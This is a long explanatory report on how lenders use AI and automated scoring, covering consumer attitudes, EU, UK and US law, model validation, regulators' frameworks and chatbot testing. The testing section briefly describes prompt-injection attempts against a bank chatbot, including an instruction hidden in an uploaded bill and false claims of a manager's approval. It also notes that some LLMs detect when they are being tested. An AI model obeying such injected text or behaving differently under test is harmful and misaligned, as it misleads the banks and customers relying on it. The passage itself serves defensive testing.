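The closest financial parallel is the trade-credit experiment in which suppliers could use a slider to change a recommended credit limit. That study measured late payments, not trust, and its users were businesses. The consumer surveys record only stated preferences. In the American survey, 47% of respondents said they would be more comfortable with an AI agent if they could always reach a person able to stop it, and 45% said the same about being able to approve each action first.

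If people are satisfied with very little control, a bank could take advantage of them by offering a slider that changes almost nothing. The slider might win as much trust as a real right to overrule the system.

### Whether distrust changes what people do

A customer who distrusts AI might leave her bank, put off applying for a loan or keep her savings in cash. The British and American surveys recorded what people said at one moment, and neither tracked whether they later did any of these things.

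Customers' behaviour may change less than their attitudes suggest. *Worse Than Human?* found that people tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. Many customers also don't notice the systems they say they dislike. Only 16% of the Americans surveyed thought they had encountered an automated credit decision, although lenders have made such decisions for decades.

People sometimes avoid AI for reasons other than distrust. When British consumers named their three main barriers to using AI for their finances, 41% included distrust of its information and 42% included feeling able to manage without help.

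Distrust seems most likely to affect customers' behaviour when a lender asks for data. In the British survey, 59% said worries about what AI would do with their information were a barrier, and only 13% would give it real-time access to their bank data. In the United States, 40% were not comfortable with AI using any of eight listed kinds of personal data, even employment history, for decisions such as loan approvals. Which? warns that people who opt out of data-sharing for privacy reasons may be at a disadvantage, as they were at the German online lender described earlier.

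If people stop applying for credit, the lender's own figures may not show it. Suppose 1,000 people from one group would normally apply and the lender would approve 42% of them. If 200 of them don't apply because they expect unfair treatment, and they are as creditworthy as the rest, the approval rate remains 42%. The lender's fairness test gives the same result as before, but 84 people who would have got a loan go without one.

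### People with the most to gain

Attitudes to AI vary among under-served people. In the British survey, the share of people willing to let AI act alone was above average among financially vulnerable people (28%) and below average among people with incomes under £15,000 (14%). It was 38% among people from ethnic minorities and 17% among White people. These percentages are not adjusted for age, and age differences between the groups probably explain some of the variation.

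Some people may prefer a machine because it isn't a person. Among people who had used AI, 31% saw it as a benefit that they didn't have to discuss financial difficulties with someone else. A borrower ashamed of her arrears might tell a chatbot about them sooner than the bank's staff.

Among Americans with household incomes under $30,000, 26% said that nothing would increase their trust in financial companies' use of AI, compared with 10% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more. The lower-income group was also more likely to name wider access to credit as a priority (27% versus 10%). Yet only 11% of all Americans counted wider access among AI's biggest benefits. If lenders use AI to approve people whom older methods refused, many of those people may not expect it and may never apply.

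Customers may be willing to use a tool that does not work for them. *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers*, from the Payments Association, a trade body, reports that vulnerable customers use digital banking about as much as others but are more than three times as likely to leave a task unfinished because a digital or AI tool did not work for them. The study counts 59% of UK adults as vulnerable, a far wider group than the people banks exclude, and the figure for unfinished tasks does not separate AI from ordinary apps and websites.

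The British survey covered only people who have a bank account and answer questions online, so it did not capture the views of unbanked adults. They are among the people who matter most to the case for inclusion.

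## What the law forbids or restricts

A law can require a lender to involve a person before refusing an applicant, or it can let software decide and give the applicant a right to human review afterwards. It can also ban the use of certain data, or make lenders meet safety requirements before they use a system. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision without a person | Forbidden, with wide exceptions | Allowed, unless it relies on sensitive data | Allowed |
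| Human review afterwards | Yes | Yes | No federal right; Colorado from January 2027 |
| Banned data | Health, ethnicity and similar data; social networks | Sensitive data in automated decisions, with exceptions | Race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics |
| Safeguards before use | AI Act, from December 2027 | A general duty to avoid foreseeable harm | No specific federal law |

### Forbidding a decision without a person

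Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, called this right a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it.

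A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her give her point of view, contest the result and have a person intervene.

How much Article 22 forbids in lending depends mainly on the word "necessary". A lender can argue that without software it could not answer thousands of applications in seconds at a price borrowers will pay. The stricter view is that automation is only convenient, because banks lent money for centuries using clerks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling this in the lenders' favour by letting a decision count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Article 22 would then do little more than require lenders to offer human review.

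The SCHUFA case concerned who makes a credit decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose its data about her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

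The court disagreed. It held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability that someone will repay, and SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

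Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Suppose one bank refuses 97% of applicants who score below 500, while another refuses 55% because it also considers their income and savings. The same score from the same bureau is probably a decision for the first bank but may not be for the second. Lenders and bureaus therefore have a reason to make sure that the score alone doesn't determine the outcome. Applicants benefit if the bank really considers other evidence, but not if it just signs off on the result the score suggests.

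The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. A lender no longer has to fit an automated decision into one of the three exceptions. It can generally rely on any of the usual legal grounds for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still normally require explicit consent or a legal ground tied to a substantial public interest. The change probably matters less in lending than elsewhere, because lenders could already argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

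US federal law allows a lender to let software make every refusal. The lender must still send an adverse action notice that gives its reasons, and it must not discriminate, although the CFPB has narrowed the ban on discrimination by removing the effects test from Regulation B.

### A right to human review afterwards

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee use the score to make the final decision, but the directive would still entitle the applicant to a review. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay,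 disclose any automated assessment, and explain how to contest the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" credit, but not mortgages.

Countries had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Many were late, and on 1 October the Commission gave 16 of them, including Portugal and Spain, two more months (Jornal Económico, *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros*, 2026; Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo*, 2026). Austria has implemented the directive through its Consumer Credit Act 2026 (APA-OTS, *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026).

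A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private lender. Until a country passes a national law implementing the directive, an applicant has to rely on the GDPR and on any older national rules that a court can interpret in line with the directive. She might also be able to sue the state for her loss, but few people would do that over a car loan.

In the UK, a lender that makes a significant automated decision must give the applicant information about it and let her make representations, contest it and get a person to intervene. She has these rights only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. To judge that, the lender must consider how far profiling produced the result, so having an employee approve every recommendation with one click is unlikely to count. The government can define "meaningful human involvement" more precisely in regulations.

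Phone-based lending is common in Kenya, whose Data Protection Act of 2019 has a rule much like Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender must tell the borrower in writing when it has made a fully automated decision, and the borrower can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with a person involved. Human review is hard to provide on very small loans. Ten minutes of work by a reviewer earning $4 an hour would cost 67 cents, about two fifths of the $1.60 a lender earns from an 8% fee on a $20 loan.

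Colorado will have the most detailed American rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) was signed by the governor on 14 May and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" a lending decision, so a lender cannot avoid the law by adding a person at the end of the process. The lender must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant or offering her materially worse terms, the lender must describe the software's role and explain how she can find out what kinds of data the software used and where the data came from. A federal adverse action notice meets this requirement if it includes the same information.

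The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the available evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. These conditions match much of what the research on human reviewers recommends. But the lender must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that a $60 review is reasonable for a $20,000 car loan but not for a $300 advance, which would leave many of the poorest borrowers without a review.

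Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the lender 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature assumed that enforcement would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee in the first budget year. The law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new version drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start date.

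Minnesota and California also have rules on automated decisions, but these offer borrowers less than they seem to. Both states exempt data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what people put on a loan application, and Minnesota also exempts banks. Where the rules do apply, Minnesota lets people question the result of profiling and find out what they could have done to get a different one. From January 2027, California will let people opt out of automated decisions or, in some cases, appeal to a person.

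A right to review also helps only those who use it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and 3% of all refused applicants ask for a review. If the wrongly refused ask at the same rate, 15 of them get a review and the other 485 go without a loan, however good the reviewer is. People who can see an obvious mistake are probably more likely to ask, but people refused because of a noisy estimate of their risk can't tell that they should.

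### Banning certain data

The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not use data from social networks or what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. They also may not rely exclusively on a person's credit history.

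These rules favour some kinds of alternative data over others. Bank transactions show income and expenses directly. A lender that counts how often applicants press backspace, or how regularly they phone their friends, would struggle to show that this is information about their finances. The directive therefore protects people from odd and intrusive scoring, but it may also stop people without a bank account from using phone records to get credit.

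Using bank data can also break the rules. A current account may show donations to a mosque, union fees and payments to a fertility clinic. EU judges read the special categories of personal data broadly enough to include data that indirectly reveals a person's religion, union membership or health, so a cautious lender would filter out these payments before scoring anyone. A British lender has a similar reason to filter them out, because using them could bring an automated decision under the UK's stricter rule.

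US law bans lenders from basing decisions on protected characteristics but has no list of forbidden data sources. In India, the Reserve Bank's 2025 directions on digital lending bar an app from reading the borrower's contact list, call logs or files, and let it use the camera, microphone or location only once, to sign her up, with her consent. The directions do not prohibit automatic refusals. India restricts the data more tightly than the decision because lending apps have used contact lists to shame overdue borrowers by messaging their families.

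A ban on using sensitive data makes discrimination harder to find, because a lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot compare approval rates between ethnic groups. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, originally let companies that build high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to companies that only use those systems and to companies that build or use other AI systems.

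A company may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job. It must restrict access, record why it needed the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It cannot pass the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor could not take a copy. An EU lender may now ask applicants about their ethnicity for testing, but must keep the answers out of its credit decisions. Applicants may not believe that it will, and those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. The extended permission does not require companies to test for bias.

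### Requiring safeguards before use

The AI Act treats software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk. The company that builds such a system must manage its risks, check that the training data is suitable, document how the system works, make it keep records automatically, and test its accuracy. It must also design the system so that a person can understand its output and override it. The company can certify its own compliance without an outside inspector.

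A lender using the system must assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor its performance, and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before first using the system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm. A bank that builds its own model also has the developer's duties. Lawyers disagree about whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act, so some of the oldest and most widely used scorecards may fall outside it, though the GDPR applies to them either way.

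The EU AI Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk class. The exemption is reasonable because detailed explanations could help fraudsters, and a delay could let a stolen identity through. But honest applicants also lose loans because of fraud checks. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the software catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags about 118 people, about 100 of them honest. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, those 100 get none of the Act's high-risk protections, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a fully automated refusal.

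The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The FCA relies largely on existing rules, above all the Consumer Duty. Since July 2023, the Duty has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must also monitor results for different groups, including vulnerable customers, and fix problems they find.

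The duty applies to any technology. A lender that learns its software misreads the payslips of people on irregular hours has to correct this, whether the software is an LLM or a spreadsheet. A customer who reports hardship and gets stuck in a chatbot loop has grounds for complaint. But the duty does not entitle anyone to credit, since refusing an unaffordable loan can be a good outcome. It also leaves firms to decide what to test and how. Customers cannot sue for a breach, but they can complain to the ombudsman.

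### The argument over the EU's delay

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for credit models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI, as Cooley notes, so a bank's chatbot in the EU already has to do this.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. Companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what counted as proof. A small lender might have paid consultants to guess what the standards would require, then paid again when they came out. Some lenders might have gone back to cruder models to avoid the Act's requirements. Machine learning tends to improve predictions for people with poor credit files, so those people could have lost loans. Supporters of the delay can also point out that borrowers are still protected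 by the GDPR and, where countries have implemented it, the Consumer Credit Directive.

Critics can answer that those laws mostly help individuals after a refusal, while the AI Act is meant to find faults that no applicant can see from a single refusal letter. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs both the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month will refuse 160,000 during the 16-month delay.

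The delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the EU market before 2 December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A lender could introduce a new model in November 2027 and keep the same design for years without meeting the requirements. It is unclear whether retraining a model on newer data would count as a substantial modification. If it does not, lenders have a reason to keep using an old design after a better one becomes available.

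Delaying the duties that depend on technical standards, such as proving that a model is accurate enough, is reasonable. The case is much weaker for the duties to tell applicants that a lender uses AI and to give a trained employee the power to overrule it, and the EU could have kept the original date for those. The EU did at least set a fixed date, whereas the Commission had first proposed tying the start to the completion of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date (Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026)).

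### One refusal under three laws

Suppose software, with no human involved, refuses Denise a car loan because the credit bureau has put a stranger's unpaid phone bill on her file. The table compares what she could demand if she lived in Vienna, Leeds or Columbus, Ohio.

| | Vienna | Leeds | Columbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that software decided | Yes | Yes | No |
| An explanation | A clear account of the assessment and its logic | Information about the decision, and about its logic if she asks | The principal reasons for the refusal |
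| Correction of the credit file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person to hear her side and review the decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| The loan | No | No | No |

In Vienna, Denise can show the lender that the phone bill isn't hers and ask it to review the decision. If the lender drew strongly on the bureau's score, the SCHUFA ruling lets her demand an explanation from the bureau as well. The court's later Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires that explanation to be one she can understand.

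In Leeds she can make the same request to the lender. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, so her position against the bureau is less certain. If the lender claims that an employee was meaningfully involved, she may lose her right to a review under the 2025 Act. She can still complain to the lender and then to the ombudsman, which can consider whether the lender treated her fairly.

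Denise's refusal notice in Columbus might give "delinquent past obligations" as a reason and will name the bureau. She has 60 days to ask for a free copy of her report. She can dispute the phone bill, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. But the lender does not have to reopen its decision, so she would need to apply again, and someone else may have bought the car by then.

The gap is wider if her file is accurate but thin, and the model has overestimated her risk because of that. In Columbus she would have nothing to dispute. In Vienna or Leeds she could show a reviewer three years of rent receipts and a letter from the care home confirming her hours, though the reviewer could still refuse her.

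## How banks and regulators check that a system is safe to use

A lender can also look for faults in its model before using it to refuse anyone. Banks call this work model risk management, which covers how staff build, independently check and monitor each model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, describes the usual stages.

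### The life of a credit model

Suppose a lender wants a new model for used-car loans. Staff first write down its purpose, such as estimating the chance that a borrower will default within a year. If the sales team later wants to use the model for credit cards, this record shows that it hasn't been tested for them.

The developers choose the data, inputs and method. They test the model first on borrowers they left out of training, then on loans from a later period. The later loans are usually harder to predict, as the South American phone study showed.

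Someone who did not build the model then looks for faults in it, a step the regulators call "effective challenge". The validator needs the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of model development may have the expertise, but lacks the independence and standing.

The validator examines the model's logic as well as its results. She might find that the field for "months since last missed payment" contains a zero for people who have never missed one, so the model treats them as if they had missed one this month. She also compares predicted default rates with actual ones, and may build a simpler model as a benchmark. If the lender bought the model, the vendor may refuse to show her the code, but she can still test it on past applicants and check how well it predicts which borrowers defaulted.

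A committee or senior manager decides whether to approve the model, and may limit approval to certain uses, such as loans up to £5,000. Validation normally comes before first use, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may justify starting earlier, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. The lender also adds the model to an inventory of every model it runs.

Monitoring starts at launch, but it takes a year to see who defaults. Meanwhile the lender can check whether its applicants still resemble the ones it built the model for. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share the lender expected:

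index = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Middle | 30% | 33% | 0.003 |
| Low | 20% | 32% | 0.056 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.113 |

Every band adds to the total whether its share rises or falls, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and anything higher means a major shift. The lender in the table should therefore find out why it is getting more low scores.

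A recession, a broken data feed or an advertising campaign that reached people with little credit history could raise the index. In the last case, the model may still be working well. Because the index uses only scores, it can also stay at zero while the model fails. If applicants look the same as before but twice as many default, the lender will not find out until the loans go bad.

When a model's predictions become less accurate, the lender can adjust the model's output, refit the model or withdraw it. A temporary adjustment, called an overlay, might add two percentage points to every probability of default until a new version is ready. Withdrawal is easier if the lender has decided beforehand what would trigger it and has kept a working replacement. Otherwise, managers will be reluctant to switch off a system that handles every application.

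### Why small groups escape validation

Say the lender has 40,000 borrowers with an average default rate of 8%, and 400 of them have thin files. The usual 95% margin of error for a default rate p among n borrowers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points for all 40,000 borrowers and 2.7 points for the 400 with thin files. If 8% of each group default, the validator can say that the true default rate is probably between 7.7% and 8.3% overall, but only that it is probably between 5.3% and 10.7% for people with thin files.

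Suppose the model predicts an 8% default rate for the thin-file borrowers, but their true rate is 6%. The lender would see about 24 defaults instead of the expected 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole portfolio, eight fewer defaults out of 3,200 would not be noticeable. The model could therefore pass validation while the lender overcharges these borrowers and refuses others like them.

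The validator would need about 2,800 thin-file borrowers to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. At 400 new loans a year, reaching that number would take seven years, and the lender will probably have replaced the model by then.

The stability index also hides changes in small groups. Suppose 4% of applicants have thin files, and a change in how a credit bureau records phone contracts raises the share of these applicants in the lowest score band from 40% to 75%. If everyone else's scores stay the same, the index for all applicants is about 0.001, but for thin-file applicants alone it could be over 0.5.

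The lender can calculate the index separately for thin-file applicants, but small samples will cause frequent false alarms. With ten score bands and 100 such applicants a month, the index will average about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. Using three bands and checking once a quarter would work better.

The April guidance gives banks little reason to make this effort. Regulators expect the most rigorous checks on "material" models, and a bank judges materiality by the model's purpose and exposure, which can be measured by portfolio size. The model for a small loan programme for recent immigrants may therefore count as immaterial, in which case the bank may do no more than list it and monitor its performance.

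### The American change of April 2026

The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had set the standard for American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew instructions from 1997 for examiners reviewing credit-scoring models.

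The revised guidance keeps most of the principles for ordinary models, including independent challenge and comparison with real outcomes. But regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although examiners can still act if weak model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies already treated their guidance as non-binding, so this partly restates their existing position more plainly.

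The new text also narrows the definition of model risk to adverse financial consequences. SR 11-7 covered "adverse consequences" in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. A bank that wrongly refuses Denise loses the £210 it could have expected to earn from her, but the loss never appears in its accounts. Its validators can therefore meet the guidance without looking very hard for people like her.

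The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The regulators describe them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The exclusion makes some sense, because a validator cannot compare a chatbot's reply with a default rate. The guidance still covers machine-learning models that return a number.

The boundary causes problems when a bank combines the two kinds of system. If an LLM misreads Denise's payslip and a scoring model then refuses her, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the LLM that caused the error. A thorough validator would test the payslip figures anyway, because the regulators treat poor inputs as a source of model risk.

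In the same bulletin, the OCC attributed the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It argued that practices suited to one bank may be wrong for another. That is fair to a small bank with a single purchased scorecard, because validating the model could cost the bank more than the model's mistakes would. The agencies also promised to seek public comment on banks' use of AI.

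### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the new federal term for AI. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC groups its sixteen components into six pillars. The last column of the table applies them to a fictional chatbot that can move a borrower's payment date.

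| Pillar | What it covers | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | It may move one payment by up to 14 days |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A borrower gets a late fee and a mark on her file |
| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Ordinary software enforces the 14-day limit |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager reviews failures every week |
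| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and recovers | Staff can switch the chatbot off and take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testers repeat their checks after every update |

A bank can sort its systems into risk tiers by the consequences of failure, how much authority each one has and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could consider, such as whether an action is reversible and whether the bank can explain it. By these criteria, software that refuses loans belongs in a high tier, even if it is an old, simple scorecard.

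None of this binds a bank. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against the document. The agency says that the technology is changing quickly, that it prefers a technology-neutral approach and that examiners should adjust their work to each bank's size and risks. It plans to update the framework regularly. Banks must still operate safely and obey the law, whatever technology they use. (The OCC wrote the framework with help from AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.)

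Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher oversight of Wall Street, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. It complains that a model can reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, while banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

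The OCC can partly answer Better Markets, because lenders must already give refused applicants specific reasons and the framework does not change any legal duty. The framework also has a compliance component, which acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. But a legal duty is weaker if nobody checks that lenders meet it. In a speech, the OCC (2024) described assigning staff skilled in complex models to fair-lending examinations of banks that used machine learning in underwriting. The OCC is now deferring such examinations, so Better Markets has a strong case on this point.

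Phillip Basil of Better Markets also objects that the framework omits the basic principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the only mention of boards is that they "may" set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives. The OCC could reply that boards already have this responsibility for everything a bank does. Still, a list of things a board may do gives little support to an examiner who finds that a board has never discussed its bank's AI agents.

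Basil also criticizes the guidance for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, but a board may set one. Banks build their limits and controls around risk categories, so if AI risk is spread across credit, compliance and operations, each department may assume that another is monitoring the chatbot.

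Well before November, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of this, based on three unnamed sources. According to the report, examiners also asked whether people oversaw the systems and whether the bank could shut them down, whether a system could access data it was not meant to, and whether AI suppliers' subcontractors met the bank's own standards. Such questions can change a bank's behaviour even if the guidance behind them is voluntary, because examiners can put pressure on the bank in other ways.

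### The British approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, sets model risk principles for British banks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists these as SS1/23. The FCA relies on its general rules, but also offers firms help with testing and publishes examples of what it has seen.

Under the FCA's AI Live Testing, firms try systems in real conditions with the regulator's support and oversight, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The separate Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and tools for earlier experiments. Sandbox tests are safer because no customer depends on the result, but a chatbot that works with invented customers may still fail a real one who is frightened and types badly.

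The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) sets out plans for two groups of about five to ten firms. The first began in October 2025, and the FCA intended to publish an evaluation after about 12 months. The law firm Freshfields reports strong support among the 67 respondents, who hoped that live testing would reduce the regulatory uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. They also named problems that it won't solve alone, such as poor data and suppliers who reveal little about their models. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* reports that participants are exploring uses that deal directly with customers.

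The FCA can learn a lot from watching these firms closely, but they are only a few of the tens of thousands it regulates. Firms also choose whether to apply, and a firm that built its system carelessly has little reason to do so. A short trial with a few hundred customers will miss most rare failures, just as validation on 400 borrowers would.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October 2026. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry, and its testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, groups these examples under the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Firms had found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to new uses of AI, and MPs had asked the FCA for practical guidance by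 the end of the year.

O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, singles out the risk of relying on one AI supplier for several services. A lender might use the same company's LLM to answer customers, spot hardship and summarise complaints. If the model fails, all three services stop, and if the supplier changes it, all three may change without any action by the lender. The supplier's own tests won't cover the lender's late-fee policy, so a lender that relies on them hasn't tested whether its chatbot explains that policy correctly.

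Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet its expectations. A firm that continues a practice the FCA has publicly criticised will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Testing a language model before release

A bank cannot list every message that customers might send, so it tests an LLM on samples. One common method uses scripted customers. A tester, or another LLM, plays a borrower whose employer has cut her hours and who wants to pay on the 28th. The bank decides beforehand what the chatbot must do:

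- recognise the hardship and offer to involve staff
- move both the due date and the direct debit
- avoid promising a fee waiver that the policy doesn't allow

The tester should check the account record as well as the conversation.

Each script needs many runs because the chatbot can reply differently to the same message. If the chatbot mishandles a script 5% of the time, it will pass a single run 95% of the time. The bank would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

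Testers also use adversarial prompts to try to make the system misbehave. They may pose as another customer, falsely say that a manager approved a refund or hide an instruction in an uploaded bill. Even if the chatbot blocks 99% of such attempts, a fraudster who tries 100 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The bank therefore needs permissions and payment limits outside the LLM to contain the damage from attempts that succeed.

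After launch, staff read a random sample of real conversations. This reveals ordinary faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a confusing phrase that makes people ask the same question twice, but it often misses rare ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. To catch those events, the bank should also read every conversation that ends in a complaint or a missed payment.

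Many banks will want another LLM to grade the replies because it can read all of them, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good ones. It flags 288 replies, only 90 of which are bad. The list is still useful for staff to read, but the bank would be wrong to report a failure rate of 2.9% when the actual rate is 1%.

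A system that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 / n. After 500 passes, that is 0.6%, or 600 customers in every 100,000. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they may not. People who write test scripts tend to spell correctly and explain their problem in order, and some LLMs can detect when they are being tested, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with obvious tests for racial bias.

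Test results can also go out of date, because a change to the bank's policies or an update to the supplier's model can break something that used to work. A bank can ask its supplier to keep it on a fixed version of the model, then repeat all the tests before it accepts a new one.

Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that lenders should not accept conduct from an AI agent that they wouldn't tolerate from a human employee. That is a good standard for deciding what counts as a failure, but a chatbot's mistake can affect more customers than an employee's. A chatbot that gets the late-fee policy wrong can mislead every customer who asks about it until somebody notices.

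### Who catches what

Internal validators, outside auditors and supervisors can all examine the same system, with different access and different powers.

| | Internal validation | Outside audit | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank's data and staff, but perhaps not a vendor's code | Whatever the contract allows | Almost anything the bank holds |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The bank | Usually the bank | The regulator |
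| When it happens | Before launch and regularly afterwards | Occasionally | At examinations, or after complaints |
| Power to stop the model | Only if managers agree | None | Yes, if its use is unlawful or unsafe |

Internal validation probably catches the most faults, because it comes first and covers the most models. But banks rarely publish what their validators find, so outsiders mainly see the faults that validation missed. Pressure from examiners mattered a good deal to the firms in Black and colleagues' interviews, and it is hard to know how thorough validators would be without it.

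Outsiders sometimes find faults because they have better data, as Bakker and colleagues did when they used census records to check a commercial credit score for racial bias. The scoring company's own test could miss the problem even if everyone there was honest.

An outside audit can also find a problem without resolving it. From 2020 to 2024 the law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart, a US lending platform, under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones, and identified a possible alternative with a smaller gap. The firm and Upstart could not agree on whether the alternative's loss of accuracy was acceptable, and the firm had no power to decide. The independent audits that Better Markets wants would have the same limit unless a regulator acted on the results.

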